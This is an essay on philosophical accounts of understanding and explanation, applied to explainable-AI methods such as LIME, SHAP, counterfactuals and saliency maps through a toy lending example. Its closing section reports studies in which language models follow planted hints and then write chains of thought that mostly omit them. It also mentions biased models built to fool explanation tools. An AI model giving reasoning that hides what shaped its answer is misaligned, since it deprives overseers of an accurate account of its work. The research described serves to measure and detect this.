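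A defender could say that we have only part of the explanation in the mayor's case, and that some unknown fact about his body made the disease inevitable. That may be true, but the same reply is much less promising for atoms if physics is right that their decay is irreducibly a matter of chance.

The philosopher D. H. Mellor tried to save the modal conception by letting necessity come in degrees. If the circumstances make an event highly probable, they *nearly* necessitate it, and the nearer they come, the better the explanation. Salmon objected that this relies on the idea that a set of facts can partially entail a conclusion. To measure partial entailment, we must first assign probabilities to every statement in the language before looking at any evidence, and there are infinitely many ways to do this and no good reason to choose one. Salmon thought that without degrees of necessity, the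 modal conception could allow only explanations that make the event certain, which he considered untenable given what we know about chance from physics.

Mellor's proposal also can't account for the explanation of the mayor's disease, because the disease was improbable. This objection seems to me decisive against necessity as an account of *all* explanation, but some explanations may still work by showing that a fact had to be so.

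### Can necessity come from something that isn't necessary?

Lipton's own worry is that the necessity conception may fail the why-regress test. He says it fails if only what is itself necessary can make something else necessary, or if we can only use explanations that we already *know* to be necessary. In the text he writes that it is "less clear" that the conception passes, but his table has "no".

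Marc Lange, who works on laws of nature, takes the first possibility seriously. His *Why do the Laws Explain Why?* starts from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges. If it is a fundamental law, it explains why every pair of charges at rest has behaved accordingly, because they had to. But the law itself could presumably have been different. If it just happens to be true, then it seems to make the behaviour of the charges inevitable only *given the law*. Many facts are likewise inevitable given that George Washington was the first President of the United States, but that doesn't make his presidency a law of nature.

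Lange concludes that whatever makes a law necessary must be necessary too, and so must whatever makes *that* necessary, and so on without end. He accepts this series, in which each fact gets its necessity from the next and none has to explain its own necessity.

This sounds like what Lipton feared, but Lange distinguishes between giving an explanation and there being one. When I answer your question, I can stop wherever I like, and you don't need to know why my answer is true. But the facts I mention must be necessary, even if neither of us can say why. Lange compares this to justification. I can justify one belief by another without defending the second, but the second must in fact be justified.

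If Lange is right, the requirement that only the necessary can confer necessity applies to the world rather than to the person asking, so the why regress can remain harmless for her. The conception would still fail if she had to know in advance that the explanation was necessary, but its defenders need not claim that she does. "Less clear" therefore seems a fairer verdict than "no".

### Strawberries and thrown sticks

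It is in mathematics that necessity looks most attractive as an account of understanding. In later work Lange argued that some mathematical explanations of physical facts work by showing that those facts had to hold whatever their causes. In his best-known example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She would have failed however she handed them out, because 23 isn't divisible by three. Anyone who sees this understands why she failed without needing to know what method she used.

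One of Lipton's own examples looks similar. Someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air with a lot of spin. A photograph taken as they fall would show noticeably more sticks near the horizontal than near the vertical, because a stick has many more ways of being horizontal. If a stick turns in every direction about its midpoint, its ends trace out a sphere. The stick is vertical only when its ends are at the two poles, but horizontal when they are anywhere on the equator. If every direction is equally likely, we should expect half of the sticks to be within 30 degrees of the horizontal and only about 13 per cent to be within 30 degrees of the vertical.

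Lipton calls this a beautiful explanation and says that the geometrical facts in it can't be causes. That makes it a difficulty for the causal conception, as he intends, but it is a weaker case for necessity than the strawberries. The sticks didn't have to end up mostly near the horizontal, since a freak throw could have left most of them upright. The causes also matter, because the spin makes it reasonable to treat all directions as equally likely. Sticks dropped upright without any spin would have stayed roughly upright. The geometry explains why very different throws give much the same result, but not why every possible throw must.

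The strawberry example avoids both problems but has the same problem as the flagpole. The philosophers Carl Craver and Mark Povich have pressed this objection against Lange. Suppose another mother succeeds in sharing her strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. It follows with mathematical necessity that she didn't start with 23. But her success doesn't explain why she didn't have 23. The explanation is presumably that she picked or bought some other number. The arithmetic is equally necessary in both cases, so necessity alone can't be what makes the original example an explanation.

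Lange can answer that when we ask why the first mother failed, we take it for granted that she had 23 strawberries and three children, whereas when we ask why the second mother didn't have 23, the number of strawberries is what we are asking about. This separates the two cases by what each question takes for granted. But a critic will say that we take the number of strawberries for granted because it was settled before the sharing began, which is a fact about causes.

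## Understanding as knowledge of causes, and Lipton's later view

On the causal conception, to understand a fact is to know something about what caused it. As Grimm notes in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, the idea goes back at least to Aristotle. On this conception, a loan officer understands why a borrower stopped paying if she knows that it was because he lost his job.

The same example shows how the conception passes all three of Lipton's tests. The officer could have known that the payments had stopped without knowing what stopped them, so knowing differs from understanding. She can know that the lost job was the cause without knowing why he lost it, so the why regress is harmless. And the stopped payments may be her main evidence that he lost his job, but the job loss can still have caused them. Lipton concludes that understanding a fact need not require more than knowing its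 causes.

### How much the three tests can settle

Lipton summarises his results in a table:

| Test | Reason | Familiarity | Unification | Necessity | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing without understanding | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Why regress | no | no | maybe | no | yes |
| Self-evidencing explanations | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Causation comes first, but not by much, because unification does just as well on the wider-pattern reading.

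A bigger problem is that a plainly wrong conception can pass all three tests. One example would be the view that understanding a fact means knowing one of its *effects*. People can know that a borrower defaulted without knowing any effect of the default. They can know that the default led the lender to sell the debt without knowing what the sale led to. And the default can be their main evidence of the sale, if they know that this lender sells its bad debts. So this view passes all three tests, even though knowing that the lender sold the debt doesn't help anyone understand why the borrower defaulted.

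The three tests don't cover the direction of explanation or its relevance. Direction makes the flagpole and its shadow a hard case for other accounts, because the shadow doesn't explain the height of the pole. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, recalls a well-known counterexample about relevance, in which a man faithfully takes birth-control pills and doesn't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. The causal conception gives the right answer in both cases, because the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height and the pills don't cause the man's failure to get pregnant. These cases are better evidence for the causal conception than the table is. Lipton himself calls his tests simple and says that a good account should capture many other aspects of explanation. The tests can show that a conception is bad, as they do with the reason conception, but they are fairly easy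 to pass.

### Three difficulties

Lipton admits three difficulties with his favourite conception, though he prefers to call them challenges. One is that philosophers have argued about the nature of causation since David Hume in the eighteenth century, and no account is generally accepted. Lipton replies that the why regress applies to philosophy too, so philosophers can use causes to explain understanding before they have explained causation. He adds that the central notions of the other four conceptions are no clearer than causation.

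This is a reasonable reply as long as people agree about what causes what, but they agree less about whether absences are causes. Lipton says that he is eating his campfire meal with a stick because he forgot to pack his spoon. This is a good explanation, although a missing spoon doesn't push or pull anything. An applicant's lack of a job is also an absence, but in the lender's program it is a 0 in the input, which is as ordinary a cause of what the program does next as a 1 would be.

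The second difficulty is that some good explanations don't cite causes. Explanations in mathematics and philosophy usually don't, and neither does the geometrical part of the explanation of the thrown sticks. Lipton responds by holding more than one conception of understanding, whereas some later philosophers have widened the idea of a cause. Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, treats causation as one kind of dependence among several. For example, Xanthippe's widowhood depended on the death of her husband Socrates, but arguably his death didn't *cause* it in the way that the hemlock caused him to die. Dependence covers more cases than causation, but philosophers haven't agreed on an account of either.

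The third difficulty is that most causes of an event don't explain it. Every event has a causal history that goes back to the beginning of the universe, but in Lipton's example, the Big Bang doesn't explain why a student's essay is late. So the causal conception needs a way to pick out the causes that explain.

### Fact and foil

Lipton starts his answer by observing that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", even when people leave the second half unsaid. The "that" is the foil, and the choice of foil helps determine which causes explain the event. A rise in temperature may explain why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

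A good answer, Lipton says, cites a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil. Suppose Smith has had syphilis and now has paresis, while Jones has had neither. Smith's syphilis may explain why he rather than Jones has paresis. But if Doe has also had syphilis and has no paresis, the syphilis doesn't explain why Smith rather than Doe has it. Paresis was a problem for the necessity conception but not for this one, because a cause can make the difference between Smith and Jones without making the disease likely.

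The lending rule works the same way. The lender refused Vera, who has savings, a missed payment and no job. It approved Tom, whose application differs from Vera's only in that he has never missed a payment, and Ruth, whose application differs from Vera's only in that she has a job.

| Applicant | Job | Savings | Missed payment | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
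| Tom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The lender refused Vera rather than Tom because she had missed a payment. But this doesn't explain why the lender refused her rather than Ruth, who had also missed a payment. Vera's lack of a job explains that. The rule and Vera's form are the same in both comparisons, and only the foil has changed. If the lender writes to Vera that it refused her because of a missed payment, and she knows Ruth, she has good reason to be puzzled.

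Vera may be interested only in her own application. If she asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the answer includes both the missed payment and the lack of a job, because changing either one would have got her the loan. Her savings didn't contribute to the refusal, although the program used them to calculate her score.

Grimm bases a general account on contrasts of this kind. He argues that people want an explanation when they think things might have been otherwise, and that they understand when they grasp what the difference between the alternatives depends on. Grasping this involves being able to anticipate how a change in one thing would change another.

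### Why causes rather than effects

Lipton's tests leave open why causes explain their effects but effects don't explain their causes. The idea that causes make a difference gives him a partial answer. He worries that saying causes *bring about* their effects is just another way of saying that they cause them, so he suggests that a cause is something like a handle for changing its effect. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but washing out the shadow with a floodlight doesn't change the pole's height. Nobody can change the speed of a galaxy, but its speed still made the difference between the red shift that astronomers observe and some other red shift.

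This view would also explain why people ask "why?" so much. Knowing about handles is useful, and we can't easily predict which ones we will need. Our curiosity now goes well beyond practical use, and Lipton compares this to how a habit of saving useful objects can lead to stamp collecting. He is "far from confident" that the view is correct.

### Foxes, rabbits and refusals

Some causes make no difference because another cause would have produced the same effect. Lipton takes an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a fox kills a rabbit in a place full of foxes. The fox's location shortly beforehand and the large number of foxes are both causes of the death, and we could explain it by citing either. But if that fox hadn't killed the rabbit, another probably would have, whereas with far fewer foxes the rabbit would probably have lived. The large number of foxes is therefore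 the better explanation.

The lending rule can produce a case like the unlucky rabbit's. An applicant with no job, no savings and a missed payment scores −2. Removing only the missed payment would raise her score to 0, which is still a refusal. Adding only a job would also raise it to 0, and adding only savings would raise it to −1. No single fact about her makes a difference to the decision, so a letter that gives the missed payment as the reason would mislead her if she took it to mean that a clean record would have got her the loan. Having fewer than two things in her favour did make a difference, and this corresponds to the large number of foxes.

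Lipton hesitates over cases like these because people often think the particular fox explains something too. He suggests that explaining *why* something happened may require a cause that made a difference, while explaining *how* it happened does not. This distinction seems to fit the two accounts of the lender's rule. The weighted sum explains how the program reaches a verdict, while the two-of-three rule correctly shows an applicant which changes would alter the verdict and which wouldn't.

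### Knowing a cause and still not understanding

Whether a cause explains its effect also depends on how someone describes the cause. Suppose decayed insulation caused a fire in a university department, and page 17 of the accident report mentions it. "Because of the event reported on page 17" identifies the cause of the fire but doesn't explain the fire. Lipton thinks a good description picks out the feature that made the difference. Here that feature is the decay, since the fire wouldn't have happened with sound insulation but would have happened even if nobody had written page 17. Researchers who find a cause inside a neural network can face the same problem. "Unit 212 was active" may be true of the cause of an output without showing which feature of that cause made the difference.

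A good description may not be enough either. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses a stock example in which a child learns from someone else that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows the cause under a good description but can't say how faulty wiring starts fires. Many philosophers would say that the child knows why the house burned down without understanding why. If so, the causal conception has a version of the problem it was supposed to solve, because knowing the cause can also fall short of understanding.

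Wei addresses this with a logic in which understanding comes in levels. At the lowest level, a person has an explanation of the fact. Ordinary understanding takes more, and in earlier work Wei modelled it as also having an explanation of why the first explanation explains the fact. For example, someone who explains the moon's constant face by its equal periods must also see why equal periods would have that effect, or they have only memorised an answer. They don't need to know why the periods are equal, which is the further explanation demanded in the why regress.

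A defender of the causal conception can accept most of this and reply that the child understands a little, and would understand more after learning about the causes in between, such as the heat from a damaged wire. On this reply, understanding still consists entirely of knowing causes.

### Lipton's second list

Lipton's 2001 essay assumed that people get understanding from explanations. He dropped this assumption in "Understanding without Explanation", published posthumously in the 2009 volume *Scientific understanding*. As Khalifa explains in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Lipton came to identify understanding with the knowledge that a good explanation would provide, instead of with the explanation itself. People might then get that knowledge without an explanation.

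This knowledge can be of causes, necessity, possibility or unification. Possibility is new, and the other three come from Lipton's earlier list. He drops reason and familiarity, which did worst in the table. He gives examples of how people can gain each of the four kinds of knowledge without an explanation.

For causes, Lipton imagines someone playing with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from the earth, Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but now and then it seems to go backwards for a while. By turning the handle of the orrery, the person can see that this happens when the earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtakes Mars. They may be unable to put this into words, and Lipton holds that an explanation has to be explicit, so they understand the backward motion without having an explanation of it. He says much the same of a scientist who has become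 expert at using a complicated machine.

Lipton's example for necessity is Galileo's argument that heavy things don't fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than that stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, the speed of falling can't depend on weight. In Lipton's view, this argument shows that the result must be true but doesn't explain it, because it only derives a contradiction from the opposite assumption.

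For possibility, Lipton considers explanations that would be good if they were true. In one example, gamblers have rigged a boxing match so that Baker, much the better boxer, will go down in the tenth round, but Abel knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. A spectator who knows about the rigging but missed the punch has the wrong explanation of Abel's win. Lipton thinks the spectator still understands that Abel would have won even without the lucky punch. In other cases, a merely possible explanation can show that things could easily have gone differently.

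The example for unification comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists learn largely from model problems with known solutions. They come to see that a new problem is like an old one, often without being able to say how the two are alike. According to Lipton, they have learned by analogy, and not by explanation, how different phenomena fit together.

### Strevens: grasping what one cannot say

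In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that to understand why something is so is to grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. A student may know on good authority that Newton's laws entail Kepler's, and may even recite both sets of laws, without seeing how Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. This student knows an explanation of Kepler's laws but doesn't grasp it, so on the simple view the student doesn't understand why they hold.

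Strevens answers the orrery example by arguing that people can grasp things they can't put into words. In his view, the person at the orrery grasps a correct explanation without being able to state it, though somebody else could. He and Lipton therefore disagree partly about the word "explanation", which for Lipton means something explicit and for Strevens means a set of facts that a person may or may not be able to express. Both think that the person at the orrery understands. They would presumably say the same of a loan officer who has typed hundreds of made-up applications into an unfamiliar program and can now tell what would change its decision, but can't state the rule.

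Strevens and Lipton do disagree about the boxing match. Strevens doubts that the spectator understands why Abel won, and he seems to be right. The rigging didn't cause the win and, unlike the large number of foxes, it didn't make a difference either, since Abel's punch would have won him an honest match. The spectator instead understands why Abel was going to win sooner or later.

Critics have objected to Lipton's argument from necessity on similar grounds. *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually* reports that they suspect understanding why something must be so has a different object from understanding the actual phenomenon. Strevens has another objection, which is that the Galileo example relies on a hunch that tying two stones together makes no difference to how they fall. He argues that if the hunch is part of the correct physical explanation, anyone who follows the argument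 has grasped part of that explanation, and if it isn't, they only have the impression of understanding. Kelp (2015) sides with Lipton in *Understanding Phenomena* and finds it intuitive that someone who follows Galileo's argument does understand why falling speed doesn't depend on mass.

Strevens holds that a correct explanation can contain falsehoods, as long as the claim it is really used to make is true. For example, physicists explain Boyle's law about gases with a model in which molecules exert no forces on each other at a distance, although real molecules do. Strevens interprets this assumption to mean that these forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds, which is true.

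The two-of-three rule invites the same treatment. It ignores the unequal weights in the lender's program, but if we replace the program's formula with

job + savings − missed payment

and keep the cut-off at 1, all eight verdicts stay the same. Read in Strevens's way, the rule claims that the inequality of the weights makes no difference to any verdict, and that is correct.

### Khalifa: some explanation would always give more

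Khalifa grants that all of Lipton's examples are cases of understanding without explanation, but argues that explanation is still the ideal by which we should measure understanding. He claims that whenever someone understands something without an explanation, some correct and reasonably good explanation would give them that understanding and more.

Khalifa argues that somebody who knows about both the rigged match and the lucky punch understands Abel's win better than somebody who knows only about the rigging. Galileo's argument, he says, rules out the explanation that things fall as they do because of their weight, but it doesn't supply the right one. Scientists who merely see that two problems are alike lack the general pattern from which both solutions follow. For the orrery, Khalifa imagines a second person who can do everything with it that the first can, and who can also give a running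 commentary. She knows more because she also knows which words describe the causes.

Kelp objects to Khalifa's treatment of Galileo. Khalifa assumes that anyone who knows the correct explanation can rule out its rivals, since otherwise they would only have made a lucky guess. But people often know explanations because somebody reliable told them. A student might learn from her teacher that acceleration depends on the net force on an object, then hear Aristotle's theory that heavier things fall faster and be unable to tell which to believe. Galileo's argument settles the question for her. Kelp says she now understands falling better than she did at the start, although she knows the same correct explanation as before.

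Khalifa could reply that he needs only one explanation that includes Galileo's result, and that a fuller account of falling would include it. The commentary on the orrery shows how easy such explanations are to construct, because he takes whatever the person without an explanation has and adds words to it. That makes his claim hard to refute but less informative about actual people. The claim doesn't imply that everyone with an explanation understands more than everyone without one. A child who has read that the earth overtakes Mars can state the explanation, but another child who has spent an afternoon with the orrery and can't state it may be much better at saying what would happen if Mars moved faster.

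Dellsén's view accepts something from both sides. He agrees that understanding *why* something is so involves having an explanation, but he argues that understanding a *phenomenon* need not. To understand a phenomenon is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what does and doesn't depend on what. On this account, Galileo's argument contributes to understanding by showing that the speed of falling doesn't depend on weight. Lipton wanted more, because he meant his examples to be cases of understanding *why*. The orrery example supports him if explanations have to be explicit, but the boxing match doesn't.

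## Experiments on inputs: scores, simple stand-ins and stated reasons

Someone who can't follow the inside of a model can still learn about it by changing its inputs and watching its outputs, much as someone learns about the planets by turning the handle of an orrery and watching what moves. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that the popular post hoc methods are all meant to explain why the model gave this output rather than another, which is a causal question. He also points out that causes are unusually easy to find here. A doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, but anyone can submit an application twice with one answer changed. If the model involves no randomness and nobody retrains it in between, any difference in the output must come from that change.

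### A simple stand-in near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes how it works. LIME makes many altered copies of the input the user is asking about, for example by greying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application. It runs the original model on every copy, then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The user sees which features matter most in the linear model, either in a bar chart or in a photograph that shows only the important parts.

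Vera has savings, a missed payment and no job, and the lender refused her. Three altered copies of her application differ from it in one answer. The lender's program approves the copy with a job and the copy without a missed payment, but refuses the copy without savings. If 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal, the formula

job + (1 − missed payment)

gives the right verdict for Vera and all three copies. Savings have a weight of zero in it, because they make no difference this close to Vera. (LIME itself would also give some weight to more distant copies, so its numbers would be less neat.)

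The formula is less reliable further away. Even if we count any result of 1 or more as an approval, it is wrong about two of the other four kinds of applicant. One of them has a job and a missed payment but no savings, and savings would have changed the decision.

Vera gains a little understanding on the unification conception, because one short formula covers her case and similar ones. She gains more on the causal conception, because the formula identifies the two facts that made a difference to her refusal. Such information can also expose a bad model. Fleisher describes a classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, which happened to appear with wolves in the training photographs.

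### Dividing up the verdict

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 in SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among its input features.

Suppose all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally likely. The lender approves four of them, so someone who knows nothing about Vera should put her chance of approval at 1/2. Someone who has read her whole form should put it at 0. Her Shapley values divide this fall of 1/2 among her three answers.

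To calculate them, we reveal her answers one at a time and record how each changes the chance. If we start with her lack of a job, the chance falls to 1/4, because the lender approves only one of the four kinds of applicant without a job. Her savings bring it back up to 1/2, and her missed payment takes it down to 0. The changes depend on the order, so we average each answer's changes over all six orders.

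| Order of the answers | No job | Savings | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, savings, missed payment | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| Job, missed payment, savings | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Savings, job, missed payment | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| Savings, missed payment, job | −1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Missed payment, job, savings | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Missed payment, savings, job | −1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| **Average** | **−1/3** | **+1/6** | **−1/3** |

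The averages add up to −1/2, as they should.

Savings get +1/6 here but had a weight of zero in the formula fitted near Vera, and neither number is a mistake. The lender would have refused Vera with or without savings, so savings made no difference to her. Their Shapley value is positive because they help some other applicants who share only some of her answers. Fleisher notes that LIME and SHAP often differ on which features matter most, and here they differ because they measure different things.

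An applicant with no job, no savings and a missed payment gets a score of −1/6 for each answer, although she would still be refused if only one of them were different. She is in the same position as Lipton's unlucky rabbit, but the scores don't show this.

Shapley values also depend on the baseline, which here is the average over all eight kinds of applicant. If we compare Vera with Tom alone, her missed payment gets −1 and her other answers get 0. If we compare her with Ruth alone, her lack of a job gets −1. The baseline therefore works like a foil, but the user often didn't choose it. On the causal conception, the scores give Vera information about the program because they show what happens when particular answers change, but they average over many comparisons when she may want only one.

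The calculation also treated the three answers as independent, although people with jobs are presumably more likely to have savings. Watson says LIME and SHAP both make this assumption, which can lead a method to query a model about people who couldn't exist. He borrows the example of pregnant men. He thinks the assumption is fine for learning about the model, such as whether it uses race, but wrong for learning about the world, where changing one thing often changes others.

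*Explainable AI needs formalization* reports a related problem with LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations, which all give importance to "suppressor" variables that have no statistical link to the thing predicted. For example, a model might estimate a lorry's load by subtracting the weight of the empty lorry from the total weight. The empty weight may be unrelated to the load, but it gets a large score because the estimate depends on it. The score describes the model correctly, but a user would be wrong to conclude from it that lorries that weigh more when empty carry heavier or lighter loads.

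### "You would have been approved if ..."

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining an output by describing a small change to the input that would have altered it. Vera could get two of these counterfactual explanations. One is that the lender would have approved her if she had had a job, and the other is that it would have approved her if she hadn't missed a payment. Each cites a difference between fact and foil, so this method comes closest to what Lipton asked of a causal explanation. It also needs no stand-in, because the altered application is run through the lender's own program.

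The smallest change is harder to identify when the inputs are quantities such as salary and age. Páez says in *Axe the X in XAI* that there is no principled way to choose a measure of closeness. A counterfactual can also be a good explanation but poor advice, since Vera can look for a job but can't undo a missed payment. It can also leave out other changes that would have worked. An applicant with nothing in her favour needs to change any two answers. She could be told truthfully in a letter that she needed a job and savings, but she couldn't tell from it that a clean payment record would have done instead of either.

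Páez's deeper objection is that people can learn from a counterfactual how to change an output, but not why it changes. Lipton's why regress partly answers this. Vera can understand why the lender refused her rather than Tom without knowing why the program penalises missed payments. But Páez is right that one counterfactual helps her little with other cases. She can't even learn from it that her missed payment and lack of a job are a sufficient feature set, meaning that together they would have guaranteed a refusal whatever she had in savings.

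Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cites Lipton's view that people can gain causal knowledge by manipulating a system. But he denies that changing a model's inputs is genuine counterfactual reasoning, because a few trials are a weak basis for generalising and the user lacks a theory of how the model works. This objection depends on how many inputs there are. A user who tries all eight applications to the lender has no untested cases left to generalise to, but nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of possible photographs.

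### Scrambling the network

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published two simple checks on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. The scrambled network could no longer classify anything, so a map that explained the classification should have changed. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

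Maps from plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, did change. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without classifying anything. People could easily have found them convincing, because a bird's outline looks like a sensible reason for calling something a bird.

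A method can pass these checks and still mislead, since passing shows only that its maps depend on what the network has learned. *Signal or noise?*, a later paper, examines maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained networks on the same data and task from different random starting points. All were accurate, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even on the simple task of recognising a normal rhythm.

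This is a good reason not to treat one network's map as a discovery about hearts. It doesn't prove that any of the maps is unfaithful, because equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the recording. The maps are also vague. A highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in a heartbeat's trace, might mean that the wave's height, shape or timing mattered. Highlighting it identifies the wave without showing which feature mattered, just as "the event reported on page 17" identifies the cause of the fire in Lipton's example without describing it.

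### What scores can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* about methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline, as Vera's did. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

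Completeness can stop a score from showing how a change in an input would affect the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts repayment from income alone. It gives Dana, who earns 30,000, a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and the average forecast over the baseline is 40 per cent. Since income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be the full difference, +20 percentage points. The score depends only on those two forecasts, so it would be the same whether the forecast rises or falls with income around 30,000. Dana can't learn from it whether a pay rise would help her.

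The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user reads the scores to judge whether the output rises or falls with a certain feature near a certain case. A user who ignored the scores could always answer "rises", which would be right for every rising model and no falling one, or toss a coin, which would be right half the time for each. For sufficiently flexible kinds of model, including ordinary neural networks, no way of reading complete and linear scores is guaranteed to do better than such guessing.

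The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. Its proof also assumes that features can take more than a few values, so it doesn't cover the lending rule. But Vera could make a similar mistake by inferring from the +1/6 that her savings affected the verdict. Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example in which researchers working on a clinical trial took Shapley values near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. The theorem implies that this inference isn't generally valid.

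The theorem concerns what the scores guarantee, so it doesn't show how often they mislead in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. Dana, for example, could ask for a forecast with a higher income.

### Explanation or rationalisation?

Even where a stand-in gives the right answers, it computes them differently from the original model. Babic and colleagues complained in 2021 that post hoc explanations give people only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they offer may have no causal connection with the model's predictions. Fleisher restates the objection in a form that is easier to defend. In this version, stand-ins probably give little understanding of the original model because they compute a different function and sometimes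 give different outputs.

Páez quotes Cynthia Rudin's argument that such explanations *must* be wrong, because if one agreed completely with the original model, people could use it instead. This is a strong argument about stand-ins for a whole model. The two-of-three rule agrees with the lender's program on every applicant, so the lender could use the rule instead. But the argument doesn't apply to a stand-in for a single neighbourhood, such as the formula fitted near Vera, which is right about all her closest neighbours but couldn't replace the lender's program.

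Fleisher accepts that stand-ins differ from their originals in both ways but denies that this prevents understanding, because scientific models also differ from what they represent. Vampire bats, for example, sometimes share blood with others that have failed to feed. Biologists explain how this could evolve with a model in which the bats interact in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions are false, but they make it easier to see that sharing benefits a bat in the long run because other bats return the favour. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods are useful in similar ways. They keep the account simple, mark features that make no difference for similar inputs, and leave out causes that the user isn't asking about.

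This is a good answer to the objection as he states it, but it doesn't show that any particular stand-in is good. A physicist knows roughly when real gases stop behaving like ideal ones, whereas Vera doesn't know how far from her application the formula holds. Fleisher acknowledges that existing methods often disagree and that people can manipulate them. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP gave innocent-looking explanations.

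Páez goes further than Fleisher and would stop calling these accounts explanations. He holds that an explanation has to be true, and that nobody can give a true one for the output of an opaque network. He thinks understanding demands less, because people can get it from an account that is only "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels but still helps passengers understand the subway system. Páez judges an account by what people can do with it, such as predict outputs or work out how to change them. He therefore prefers stand-ins for the whole model, such as small decision trees, in which users can also follow the branches that lead to other outputs.

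His premise that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers seems to be mistaken. He defends it partly by saying that many different settings would predict equally well, but anyone who has the network can read the weights it actually uses. His other premise, that people don't learn how the inputs are related to the output by reading the weights, is better. It is a good reason to give users a simpler account, but it doesn't show that a true explanation is impossible.

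### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to use an explanation of a model to learn about what the model predicts. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argued that inexact explanations can help them do this if they test the hypotheses that the explanations suggest. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argued that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model wouldn't be enough to show how the world works.

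Even if a model has never failed to forecast a storm, and a completely faithful explanation shows that it relies on a barometer, it doesn't follow that barometers cause storms. Oh and Jin argue more generally that we test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its results the way nature does. More accurate models and more faithful explanations can't settle that question, and Oh and Jin say the same of accounts of a network's internal parts.

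They accept that a model can suggest hypotheses, but think even a candidate hypothesis needs support from elsewhere, such as established theory or the possibility of an experiment. Oh had already asked for such tests in 2024, so this is less of a reversal than it may look. In the later argument, they explain why the tests are always necessary.

### Reasons that language models write out

Large language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text, can write out reasons for their answers. Many write a "chain of thought", a passage of reasoning before the final answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached the answer. Researchers have tested whether it is one by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

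In one version of a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across 13 kinds of task, hints like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

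Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same idea in 2025 with "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. That was better than in 2023, but both models still usually left the hint out of their reasoning.

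*Lie to Me (2026)* applies a similar design to 12 models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The researchers counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. This happened in 10,276 runs, about 29 per cent of those with hints, and the researchers then checked whether the reasoning in these runs referred to the hint.

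This way of counting could err in either direction. Some models give different answers when the same question is repeated, so a few of the changes may have had nothing to do with the hint, in which case an explanation that didn't mention the hint left nothing out. Reasoning could also mention a hint only to dismiss it, and still end with the suggested answer.

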